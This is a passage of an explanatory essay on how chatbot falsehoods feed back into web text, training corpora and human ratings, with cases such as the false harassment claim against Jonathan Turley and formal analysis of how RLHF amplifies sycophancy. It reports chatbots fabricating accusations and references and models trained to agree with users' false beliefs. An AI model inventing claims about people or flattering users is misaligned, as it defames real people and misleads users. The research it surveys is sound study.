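# How AI-Generated Falsehoods Return to Training Data, and Who Is Responsible for the Harm

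## The feedback loop and the question it raises

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write by predicting likely next words. They sometimes produce generated falsehoods, which are false statements of fact presented as true. A falsehood that the model invented is commonly called a hallucination. People put some of this text on the web, knowingly or not, and developers, the organisations that train models, collect web text to train new ones. A false statement can therefore return as training material for a later model, or as a search result that a chatbot uses. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's output becomes part of its input. Some of the false statements concern real people, and it is hard to say who is responsible for the harm because so many parties contribute to the loop.

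### One accusation, followed around

In the spring of 2023, Eugene Volokh, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors had been a problem at American law schools, and requested at least five examples with quotations from newspapers. Three of the five examples it gave appeared to be false. In one of those three, a former Georgetown student accused Jonathan Turley, a real law professor, of making suggestive comments and trying to touch her on a law school trip to Alaska. ChatGPT cited a Washington Post article of March 21, 2018. According to The Washington Post's *ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts* (2023), the article did not exist, there had been no trip, and Turley did not work at Georgetown. Turley said that no student had ever made such an accusation. The newspaper did find a story from that month that mentioned Turley,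 but it was about the lawyer Michael Avenatti, his former student.

Turley then wrote an op-ed in USA Today about the false accusation. A day or two later, reporters from the Post put Volokh's question to Bing, Microsoft's chatbot. Bing repeated the accusation and listed Turley's op-ed, which denied it, among its sources. Turley called an allegation of this kind "incredibly harmful", and he had no journalist or editor to ask for a correction.

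The falsehood had gone from a model to a person, from the person to a web page, and from the page to a second chatbot in under two weeks. It spread that fast because Bing searched the web when the question came in, so it could find the op-ed without anyone training a new model. Falsehoods can also spread more slowly, through training. A crawler, a program that moves from page to page and copies the text, collects the op-ed or a careless summary of it. A developer adds the copy to the training data for the next model, which can then repeat the accusation without linking to any page.

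Kevin Roose, a technology reporter at The New York Times, may be an example of the slower route. After he wrote about the Bing chatbot in 2023, friends sent him screenshots in which unrelated chatbots disparaged his work. Google's Gemini described his journalism as sensationalist, and Meta's Llama 3 produced a rant that ended "I hate Kevin Roose." Krueger and Osler, whose research VICE covers in *AI Chatbots Are Spreading Rumors About Real People*, suggest that online commentary about the Bing affair had entered the training data of these later systems. This conjecture is hard to check because, as Shao (2025) points out in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, outsiders have little information about which data developers use or how the data shape a model.

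### How developers train a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to turn a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next token, which may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." At the start of training, the model's predictions are close to random. The training program compares each prediction with the token that actually follows in the text and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. After many repetitions, the model gives high probability to "right" and some to "around" and "back". It writes an answer by drawing one token at a time from such probabilities, so the same question can get different answers.

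This stage, pre-training, uses the training corpus, the collection of text from which a model learns. The procedure doesn't test whether a sentence is true, so it adjusts the weights to predict the words of false sentences just as it does for true ones. A model can also produce a falsehood that was not in the corpus. If it has learned how accusations, newspaper quotations and professors' names usually go together, it can assemble a new accusation. The law article *Where's the Liability for Harmful AI Speech?* (2024) is largely about this second possibility and treats such claims as ones that may never have appeared in the training data.

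Much of the corpus comes from the open web, which OpenAI crawls with GPTBot. The company adds material from business partners, users and paid trainers. It filters out some of what it collects, giving as examples hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that compile personal information. It doesn't mention false statements, which would be much harder to filter because a false sentence can look exactly like a true one. OpenAI also uses a growing amount of synthetic data, meaning training data that a model has produced. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of a model from September 2026, lists synthetic data from other models too, along with public web pages and public and private datasets. The companies include this synthetic data deliberately, but the term also covers model-written text that a crawler picks up from the web without anyone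 noticing, and this second kind could carry the Turley accusation.

After pre-training, a language model can continue text but is not yet a good assistant. Developers then train it further, and one important method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People read two or more answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers by how much people would tend to prefer them. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The human raters never see most of these answers, so the training relies on the reward model's predictions of what they would prefer.

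Retrieval, unlike training, leaves the model's weights unchanged. When a user asks a question, the system looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the question, and the model uses both to write its answer. The "search the web" button in many chatbots does this. A bad answer that comes from retrieval may disappear once the bad page does, while a falsehood learned in training can remain in the weights after every page that carried it is gone. Retrieval often makes answers more accurate, but it depends on which documents are available. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, a summary that appears above search results, cited as fact a human-written April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. Shao uses the case to show that a system can produce a confident falsehood when nobody at the company meant to mislead anyone.

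### Errors and biases

Checking the statement about Turley against the facts is enough to show that it is an error. A bias, by contrast, is a skew across many outputs, and it can exist even when every output is true. A model that mentioned a suspect's nationality only when the suspect was foreign might never state a falsehood, but it would still give readers a distorted picture.

Whether a tilt counts as a bias depends on the standard of comparison. Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, discuss bias as deviation from a reference standard, such as the distribution of the data, the usual practice in a profession, or a norm about how people ought to be treated. By that account, the same tilt can be a bias in one setting and intentional alignment in another. Researchers do not define bias consistently, and Yun, Wagner and Heilinger, in *It is not About Bias but Discrimination*,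 try to clear up what they see as conceptual confusion about the term.

The source of a model's bias matters when assigning blame. *Should ChatGPT be Biased?* (Ferrara, 2023) traces biases to training data and algorithms, but also to product design and policy decisions. An acquired bias is a systematic tilt for or against a group or claim that a model picked up from data or feedback without anyone writing it in. For example, if most crime reports in the training data that mention a certain minority describe its members as offenders, the model may become biased against that minority even though no engineer intended it. A designed bias is one that somebody chose. Anthropic trains its models towards the values in a published constitution. When the Post's reporters repeated Volokh's question on the free version of ChatGPT, it declined to answer and cited a content policy, which also reflects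 a company's choice.

The line between biases a developer chooses and biases a model acquires is not clear. RLHF is a deliberate process, and a developer may write the raters' instructions with care, but raters also bring habits and prejudices that the instructions don't mention. A bias that enters this way is acquired in the sense that the developer didn't choose its content, even though the developer chose the process that introduced it.

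### Three loops

So far "the loop" has meant the path from a model's output to a web page and back. There are at least two other loops, and an argument about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

In the corpus loop, model outputs become training text. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) has a compact description of it. Let $c$ be a context, that is, the words so far. Let $P_t(\cdot \mid c)$ be the probabilities that the model gives to the next word after training round $t$, and let $Q_t(\cdot \mid c)$ be how often each word actually follows that context in the data for the next round. With unlimited data and ideal training, the new model simply matches the data:

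$$P_{t+1} = Q_t$$

Suppose 3 percent of the sentences in the new data that begin a certain way end in the same false claim. The next model will then give that claim a probability of 3 percent after that beginning. Because $Q_t$ contains text from earlier models as well as from people, each model's probabilities affect how often the claim appears in later training data. The effect over many rounds depends on the mixture of model and human text, including any loss of rare content and accuracy, which researchers call model collapse.

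Text can be published without a human author. Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, writes the articles in the online encyclopedia Grokipedia. Registered users can suggest changes, but Grok reviews the suggestions (Dezső, *Elon Musk’s latest move*). The Guardian reported that when the historian Richard Evans looked up his own entry in 2025, it named the wrong doctoral supervisor and the wrong predecessor in his Cambridge chair. A crawler that copied that page would have collected falsehoods about a living man in the form of an encyclopedia article.

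In the ratings loop, a model produces answers, people judge them, and their judgements become rewards that shape the next version's answers, without anyone having to publish anything. Some judges are paid workers whom Anthropic engages through outside platforms to select preferred answers, and others are ordinary users. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) allows for chats to enter training when a user presses a feedback button or otherwise agrees to it. People may reward a false answer because they like it, and the reward model has no separate access to the facts.

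In the belief loop, a reader accepts a model's false answer, then repeats it to colleagues, writes it into a report, or comes back with questions that assume it is true. One reason this might happen easily, according to the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane, quoted in Lab Manager in 2023, is that people signal doubt with phrases like "I think", pauses and corrections, while generative models answer fluently and confidently without any such signs. The belief can be a bias as well as a single false fact. In one example from the same commentary, a model gives Black defendants higher risk scores, and judges who have absorbed the pattern may change how they sentence.

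The loops feed one another. The fact-checking site SEE Check describes how "bixonimania", a disease that does not exist, got into the scientific literature. Researchers had planted it, so no model invented it, but Osmanović Thunström, a researcher who spoke to the site, thinks that authors probably asked a chatbot for rare conditions and cited what it gave them without reading the reference. If so, they believed the falsehood first, and their papers could then become training data. Ratings can also affect training data. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026), people choose the model outputs they prefer, and those outputs are used to train the same model or others. In *The Narcissus Hypothesis*, Cadei and Internò (2025) conjecture that both RLHF and recycled conversations between people and models push models towards agreeable answers. They treat RLHF as explicit social feedback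 and the recycled conversations as implicit social feedback.

### What "group patterns" can mean

People sometimes draw conclusions about responsibility from the claim that a model's outputs only reflect group patterns. That claim has two senses, each referring to a different group.

In one sense the group is the people whom the output describes. An output about a person may reflect what is typical of people like them, and not what that person did. Resnik (2025), in *LLMs Are Biased Because They Are LLMs*, considers a definition of bias that fits this exactly. Write $P(o)$ for the probability of an output $o$ when one ignores the input, and $P(o \mid a)$ for its probability given the particular input $a$. Bias is then

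$$B = \frac{1}{D\big(P(o \mid a)\,\|\,P(o)\big)}$$

where $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two distributions are apart and is zero when they are the same. If the details of a case hardly change the output, $D$ is close to zero and $B$ is very large. A risk score that barely moves when one swaps one defendant's record for another's would be biased in this sense. It would tell a judge about a category of defendants and almost nothing about the one in court.

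In the other sense, the group is the people whose contributions produced the output. For the Turley accusation, these included Volokh's question, OpenAI's training choices, and presumably thousands of journalists' reports on real cases, which supplied the style. Bing's version also drew on Turley's op-ed and Microsoft's search engine. None of these people wrote the accusation. Shao observes that hallucinations often lack an identifiable author, and copying makes an author even harder to identify. In Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop*, the search consultant Lily Ray describes how automated sites copy an invented detail from one machine-written article, and further sites copy them, until the detail has several citations. By then, as PPC Land's *The AI Slop Loop* summarizes her point, nobody can trace the claim to a single origin.

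Either sense can apply without the other. One programmer could write a rule that lowers the score of every loan applicant from a certain district. The score would reflect a group rather than the applicant's own conduct, though it would have only one author. Conversely, hundreds of volunteers might contribute to an accurate encyclopedia entry about what one politician did on one afternoon.

The argument to be tested is that if an output reflects no individual's conduct, no individual can be blamed for it. Much of its appeal comes from confusing the person an output describes with the people who contribute to it. If "no individual's conduct" means the conduct of the person described, the premise is true of the accusation against Turley, and it follows that nobody may blame Turley on the strength of that accusation. But nothing follows about OpenAI, Microsoft or anyone who passes the story on.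 For the argument to apply to them, the premise has to mean that no contributor's conduct lies behind the output in a way that matters for blame, which is a much stronger claim.

Who is responsible is also disputed. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) grants that it may become unclear how to divide responsibility among developers, deployers (the organisations that offer or use a model in their own products or work) and end users, but denies that the technology eliminates responsibility. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) assigns a share to developers, who choose the training data and safety constraints; to deployers such as hospitals and newspapers, which decide how their staff may use the model; and to users, who write the prompts. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a harm occurs and no one seems to meet the conditions for being responsible. Whether the feedback loop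 produces such gaps depends partly on how it works, because it matters whether a contributor could have foreseen a falsehood and stopped it.

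## How a false output gets back to a model

A falsehood returns to a model in several steps. A model generates it, someone publishes it, a crawler or search engine collects the page, and a developer's filters keep or drop the page. A page that passes the filters can reach a later model through training or retrieval. Researchers have measured some of these steps, but they have mostly had to infer that a falsehood entered a model's weights.

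### Why models produce falsehoods

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

They argue that such errors would occur even if the training corpus contained no false statement at all. Imagine a list of plausible statements, half of them true ones from the corpus and half of them false ones that someone picked at random. A program has to mark each one as valid or as an error. Any language model can do this job if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. A model that sorts badly will also write badly, because producing a true sentence means, in effect, passing over all the false ones that could have stood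 in its place. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound:

$$\text{err} \geq 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model produces a false statement, $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share of the list that it sorts wrongly, and $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements that could plausibly occur. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, the gap between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the corpus. For birthdays the middle term is small, because everyone has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Pre-training keeps $\delta$ small too, since a model with a large $\delta$ could improve its predictions just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. Because both terms are small, the result depends mainly on the sorting errors.

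The number of false outputs a model produces depends on the kind of fact. A model trained on enough text can tell a correct spelling from a misspelling that was not in its training data, because spelling follows patterns. It can learn a person's birthday only from text that states it, because other people's birthdays don't help predict it.

To estimate how many such facts a model will lack, Kalai and colleagues adapt an idea of Alan Turing's. If many items in a sample turn up exactly once, then many others probably exist that did not turn up at all. They define the singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, as the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number $N$ of training examples. For facts without a pattern, they prove that with a probability of at least 99 percent

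$$\text{err} \geq \text{sr} - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any of the questions has. For birthdays $m$ is 364. Suppose the corpus has 100 million such examples and a fifth of them are singletons. The two middle terms then take off about two percentage points, so a well-calibrated model will be wrong at least 18 percent of the time.

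Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears on many pages. They are more likely to get a date of birth wrong if it appears only in a single obituary, and the same is presumably true of most details of most people's lives.

Hallucination is not inevitable. A program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, and otherwise answers "I don't know", never hallucinates. But it predicts ordinary text poorly, and pre-training favours good predictors.

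The theorem assumes clean data, so it covers only the falsehoods that a model adds. Real corpora already contain many errors, and models reproduce some of them. The feedback loop adds more errors to the corpora.

Later training removes some errors, including common misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues argue that others survive because of the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none, so guessing scores higher, as it would even with a 1 percent chance. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such tests, a model that always signals its uncertainty will rank below an otherwise similar model that always guesses.

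They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the question and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With $t = 0.9$, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80 percent sure can expect $0.8 - 0.2 \times 9 = -1$ point from answering, so it does better to abstain. Their argument is about incentives, and they include no experiment to show how much of the error rate those incentives cause. The argument also applies to models that search the web, because when a search finds nothing useful, guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining if wrong answers aren't penalized.

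### How much model-written text is on the web

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, dated January 2019 to August 2026. Common Crawl is an open archive of the web, and many training corpora include filtered text from it. The paper estimates that about 24 percent of pages in the last snapshot contained text that a model had written or edited (95 percent credible interval: 22.9 to 24.4 percent). The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

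Detectors, programs that estimate from wording whether a model wrote a text, sometimes flag human writing and sometimes miss AI text. Visokay and colleagues measured the false alarms by running detectors on web snapshots from before 2022, when the web held so little model-written text that practically every flag had to be wrong. Their main detector, Open Pangram, flagged 4.5 percent of the English-only pages from that period and 28.5 percent of the pages that mixed English with another language. As a check, they ran a stronger commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages, and it flagged two. They measured the misses on collections of texts of known origin, where Open Pangram caught about 72 percent of the English texts that a model had written entirely.

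With a single detector, the correction would work as follows. Let $\theta$ be the true share of pages with AI text, $a$ the share of those pages that the detector catches, and $b$ the share of human pages that it wrongly flags. The share it flags overall is $f = a\theta + b(1-\theta)$, which gives

$$\theta = \frac{f - b}{a - b}$$

If the catch rate $a$ is 0.725, the false-alarm rate $b$ is 0.045 and the detector flags 25 percent of pages, the true share is about 30 percent. The researchers' model combines two detectors and lets the false-alarm rate vary with language, page length, type of site and the site's position in the web. The catch rate is the model's weakest input, because the researchers had no labelled sample of AI text from the web. For languages other than English, they based the main detector's catch rate on a single collection with machine text from 2023-era models, where the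 detector caught only 36 percent of the machine text.

AI text is more common on less central websites. Visokay and colleagues measured centrality with PageRank, which scores a site by how many well-linked sites link to it. In the least central group, 27.5 percent of pages contained AI text, compared with 11.6 percent in the most central group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. The two least central groups, made up of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, accounted for 79 percent of the growth in AI text since December 2021. They also hold about 70 percent of all pages, so their share of the growth is only somewhat larger than their share of pages. Only about 6 percent of government pages and about 6 percent of university pages contained AI text.

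The Pew Research Center found a much lower share. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, examined 10,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl's July 2026 collection and found significant signs of AI authorship in 10 percent. Visokay and colleagues, who also used Open Pangram, put the share for English-only pages at 32.8 percent. In Pew's sample, the share was over a third among pages published after ChatGPT's release.

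The figures differ partly because Pew reported the share of pages flagged, without correcting for its detector's errors. Pew also seems to have used a stricter threshold, since its detector flagged only about 1 percent of .com pages in snapshots from before ChatGPT, well below the false-alarm rate in the other study. A stricter threshold misses more AI pages. A detector that caught only 30 percent of AI pages and wrongly flagged 1 percent of human ones would flag 10 percent of the web if the true share were 31 percent. It is uncertain whether Pew's detector missed that many, and the two teams may also have differed in which pages they counted. Both found that the share is rising and is lowest on .edu and .gov pages.

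### Why this is not the share of falsehoods

All these figures measure whether a person or a model wrote the text, not whether it is accurate. A plumber's page that a model polished counts as AI text even if every price on it is correct, but a page that someone typed by hand after believing a chatbot does not. Turley wrote his op-ed himself, so no detector should have flagged it, yet it carried a model's falsehood to a second chatbot. Estimating how much of the AI text is false would require the error rate of the AI text that people publish, which neither study measured.

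The share of machine-written text in a training corpus is also unknown, because developers filter what they collect, remove duplicates and give some sources more weight than others. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) offer some evidence that machine-written text gets past at least one kind of filter. They classified websites from Common Crawl's archives of January to July 2026 and found that a model had written most or all of the prose on 20.9 percent of them, up from 2.0 percent in late 2022. They used the quality filter of Dolma, an open training corpus, which rejects pages for faults of form such as heavy repetition, too few common English words or too many bullet points. They classified a site only if at least 15 of its pages passed this filter and some further checks, so every machine-written site they counted had pages that the filter would accept.

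Fluent machine prose has few of the faults that such a filter checks for. Still, He and Govindan counted sites rather than the amount of text on them, and a thousand small sites may add less text to a corpus than one large encyclopedia. Developers may also use stricter filters than Dolma's.

Some text is excluded before any filter runs, because sites can ask AI crawlers not to collect their pages. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) cites research which found that reputable news sites do this more often than sites that carry misinformation. If crawlers respect these requests, the text they collect will be somewhat less reliable than the web as a whole. The finished corpus could still be more or less reliable than the web, because developers also license text from publishers.

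### Machine-written pages in search answers

Retrieval is easier to study because search chatbots show their sources. Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, through the same web interfaces ordinary users see. The answers cited 26,266 different sources. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them, and a commercial version of Pangram classified about 16 percent of those as AI-generated.

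AI-generated pages made up 27.8 percent of Copilot's readable sources, 14.7 percent of Gemini's, 9.4 percent of Perplexity's and 7.3 percent of ChatGPT's. The 25 domains that the services cited most, which included Wikipedia and government sites, supplied only 2.9 percent of the AI-generated sources. The rest came from many other sites, most of which appeared only once or twice.

The 16 percent figure is probably too low. The researchers also tested the detector on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written text. If a model wrote all of them, the detector missed 31 percent. But Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check whether the AI-generated pages were accurate, so their figure, like those for the web at large, doesn't measure how much of the text is false. It shows that a falsehood on an obscure machine-written page has a real chance of reaching a user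 through a search chatbot, but not how often this happens.

The researchers He and Govindan found something similar in ordinary web search. They sent 10,000 how-to questions to Bing in 2025. Of the sites in the results that they could classify, 13.6 percent were mostly machine-written. For about two thirds of the questions, at least one such site appeared in the top 20 results.

### Five cases

When a model repeats a falsehood it learned in training, there is no link back to the source page. To show that the falsehood came back through training, someone would ideally find it in the training corpus, turn off the model's access to search, and compare a model trained before the falsehood appeared with one trained after. Only one of the following cases comes close to that.

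| Case | Who or what made the original error | Route back | What is documented | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nonexistent 1948 paper by Claude Shannon | A person made up the title, chatbots the contents | Retrieval | Chatbots' summaries appeared on a blog, and Bing then presented the paper as real | Very little |
| References to academic papers that don't exist | People or models, depending on the reference | Retrieval; training is doubtful | ChatGPT vouched for one reference by pointing to a page that cited it | That a model made up a particular reference |
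| "Bixonimania", a planted disease | Researchers, on purpose | Unclear | Chatbots named the disease, and researchers passed it on | That the researchers got it from chatbots |
| "Vegetative electron microscopy" | Scanning software, and probably a translation slip | Training | GPT-3 produced the phrase and GPT-2 did not | Which part of the training data supplied it |
| Wikipedias in small languages | Translation programs | Training | Many pages are uncorrected machine translations | That later models learned from their mistakes |

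The simplest case began in 2023, when Daniel Griffin, who studies web search, asked two chatbots, Inflection's Pi and Anthropic's Claude, to summarise "A Short History of Searching", a nonexistent 1948 paper by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Both chatbots produced summaries, and Griffin put them on his blog. Will Knight reported in WIRED that October that Microsoft's Bing then described the paper as if it were real. Because the paper doesn't exist, a search for it could only find pages that mentioned it, and those pages contained the chatbots' inventions. A false claim about a well-known event would appear among thousands of accurate pages.

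Invented academic references are far more numerous and have a longer history. *The mystery of the phantom reference* traces one to the author guidelines for journals published by Elsevier, where it was a sample citation showing the correct format. A search of the Web of Science index found 398 citations of this nonexistent paper by October 2017, years before ChatGPT was released.

Models have since added to the number of fabricated references. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked all the papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one reference to a work that doesn't exist. Half of these papers came from one conference in late 2025. In biomedicine, *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) draws on an earlier audit in which the same team flagged thousands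 of suspected fabrications in PubMed Central, a free archive of papers. One article on urinary surgery had 18 fabricated references out of 30. The team notes that an audit of published papers can't show which model produced a reference, so they then asked 26 models for references directly.

Counts of invented references can be too high because a program can report a real paper as missing. An early version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) gave a "phantom rate" of 17 percent for surveys of AI research. A second check of the source files of 50 surveys found 13 invented references, all in four of the surveys.

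In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian who blogs as aarontay (2025) describes a nonexistent paper that had gathered 43 citations in Google Scholar. When Google Scholar finds a reference that it can't match to a document, it may create an entry from the reference alone, and that entry can collect citations like any other. When aarontay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper, it answered that the paper existed and gave as its source a journal's web page that cited the paper. The paid version sometimes recognised the reference as fake, because it found a social media post in which someone had exposed it.

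This documents the retrieval step, but the origin of the reference is uncertain. Some of the papers that cite it are dated 2019 and 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. aarontay suspects human error, but notes that the citing papers come from such poor sources that their dates may be wrong.

aarontay thinks it unlikely that references like this also return through training, because each makes up a tiny fraction of the data, and knows of no study that has tested this. The objection has some force, but a model's probabilities depend on the context. If two authors' names appear together mostly before a false title, the model may learn to produce that title after them, even if it is rare in the corpus as a whole. The case of "vegetative electron microscopy", below, suggests that this can happen.

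Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* reports that the team of Almira Osmanović Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up a disease called bixonimania in 2024 and put two fake studies of it on a preprint server, a site where researchers post papers before review. The studies, which are no longer online, blamed the disease on staring at screens and rubbing one's eyes. Smithsonian Magazine says a user who told ChatGPT about sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids might have been told that bixonimania was the cause. Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* reports that other popular chatbots named it too.

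The last step depended on people. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) attributes part of the spread to researchers who relied on AI output, which agrees with Osmanović Thunström's guess about how the disease got into the literature. That guess is plausible, since anyone who had read the fake studies would have had good reason to doubt them, but it remains a guess unless the papers' authors confirm it. It is unclear whether the chatbots found the studies by searching or had learned the disease's name in training. Tangermann's account suggests that the trick worked quickly, which would fit searching better, because a new round of training usually takes months.

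The best evidence that falsehoods reach models through training comes from "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless but technical-sounding phrase. Aaron Snoswell, Kevin Witzenberger and Rayane El Masri traced it in a 2025 article for The Conversation. In the 1950s the journal Bacteriological Reviews printed two papers in columns. When someone later scanned them, the software read straight across the page and joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the next. The phrase appeared again decades later in papers by Iranian scientists, probably through a mistranslation, because the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

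The three researchers then gave several language models passages from the old papers to complete. GPT-3 regularly supplied the nonsense phrase, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. Later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, still produced it. The researchers used this comparison to identify Common Crawl as the most likely source. It is close to the before-and-after comparison needed to support a claim about training data, but the models also differed in other ways, such as size, so it doesn't establish which data caused the error. The test also used passages from the papers in which the error began, so it is weak evidence of how often the phrase would appear in normal use.

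No language model made the original mistake, so the case documents only the second half of the corpus loop, in which an error on the web ends up in a model's weights. In the first half, a model's error reaches a published page. The newer scientific papers that contain the phrase are examples of this if their authors got the phrase from a chatbot. That is an inference for any particular paper, because the phrase was already in print.

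False outputs may get back to models most easily through Wikipedias in small languages, a problem Jacob Judah described in MIT Technology Review in 2025. Kenneth Wehr, who looked after the Greenlandic edition, found that people who did not speak the language had written almost all of its articles, many of them with translation software. Volunteers who work on editions in four African languages estimated that 40 to 60 percent of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. Many of the errors are garbled words and grammar, though a bad translation can also turn a true sentence into a false one.

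Bad pages have a larger effect when there is less text in a language to train on. In English, a few thousand bad pages are a tiny share of billions. For a language with few speakers, Wikipedia may be one of the largest bodies of text online, so the same number of pages can make up a large part of what a model learns from. A translation program trained on them may reproduce their mistakes, and the next volunteer who uses it may paste those mistakes into new articles. Judah's reporting documents the state of the pages. The harm to later models is inferred from developers' use of Wikipedia as training data, and measuring it would require comparing models trained with and without the bad pages.

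## How human ratings can reward false statements

In the ratings loop, a false answer can become more common because raters prefer it. The increase depends on how strongly they prefer it, how hard the developer trains towards their preferences, and how likely the model was to give that answer before this training.

### From comparisons to probabilities

To turn raters' choices between pairs of answers into a score for each answer, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a reward $r(x,y)$, and it sets the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to another answer $y'$ at

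$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

The predicted choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the difference is zero, raters are equally likely to pick either answer. If 60 percent of raters pick $y$, the difference is the logarithm of the odds, $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$. The training program adjusts the reward model until its predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

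Without any restraint, training the language model on these rewards would push it towards whichever single answer scores highest. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, which here means the model as it was before RLHF. They look for the probabilities $\pi$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

where $D$ is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\beta$ is the optimisation pressure. A large $\beta$ makes the penalty small. With ideal training, the solution is a tilted version of the base model:

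$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

The number $Z$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rest of the formula multiplies the old probability of an answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Suppose that all false answers to a question share one reward, all true answers share another, and raters comparing a false answer with a true one prefer the false one 60 percent of the time. The two rewards then differ by $\ln 1.5$, so training at $\beta = 1$ multiplies the odds of a false answer by 1.5. If the base model answered falsely 10 percent of the time, its odds were 1 to 9. Training raises them to 1 to 6, so the model now answers falsely 14.3 percent of the time. If the developer chooses $\beta = 2$ with the same raters, training multiplies the odds by $1.5^2 = 2.25$ and the share of false answers rises to 20 percent.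 At $\beta = 5$ it reaches 46 percent.

### When training adds false answers

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. Sycophancy, for them, means agreeing with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. Let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it does not. Training then changes the share of agreeing answers by

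$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[A] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(A,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}$$

The covariance is positive if agreeing answers tend to have a higher $e^{\beta r}$ than the base model's other answers. Sycophancy therefore increases exactly when agreeing answers are over-represented among those the reward model scores highly, with the highest scores counting most.

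Because $A$ is either 0 or 1, one can also write the change as

$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $p$ is the share of the base model's answers that agree with the user, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ over agreeing and correcting answers. In the example, with the reward of true answers set to zero, $p = 0.1$, $m_1 = 1.5$, $m_0 = 1$ and $Z = 1.05$. The change is $0.09 \times 0.5 / 1.05 \approx 0.043$, which is the rise from 10 to 14.3 percent.

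The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the base model almost always corrects the user or almost always agrees. If it gives the false answer once in a thousand times, the same raters raise that to only 1.5 times in a thousand at $\beta = 1$. Bad ratings increase false answers most when the model sometimes corrects the user and sometimes agrees. If Kalai and colleagues are right about which facts models fail to learn, the model will often be inconsistent in this way about the details of ordinary people's lives.

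When optimisation pressure is weak, the direction of the change depends on the mean reward gap, which is the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of correcting ones. If the gap is positive, light training makes the model more sycophantic. Harder training can reverse the effect, because $e^{\beta r}$ gives very high rewards so much weight. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while nine in ten correcting answers have a reward of 0 and the tenth has a reward of 5. The mean gap is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, so a little training increases agreement. At $\beta = 1$, however, $m_1$ is about 2.7 and $m_0$ is about 15.7, so training reduces agreement.

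The gap comes from the raters. Shapira and colleagues trace it to mixed pairs, in which a rater compares an agreeing answer with a correcting one. Their mixed-pair bias statistic is the average, over such pairs, of the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer:

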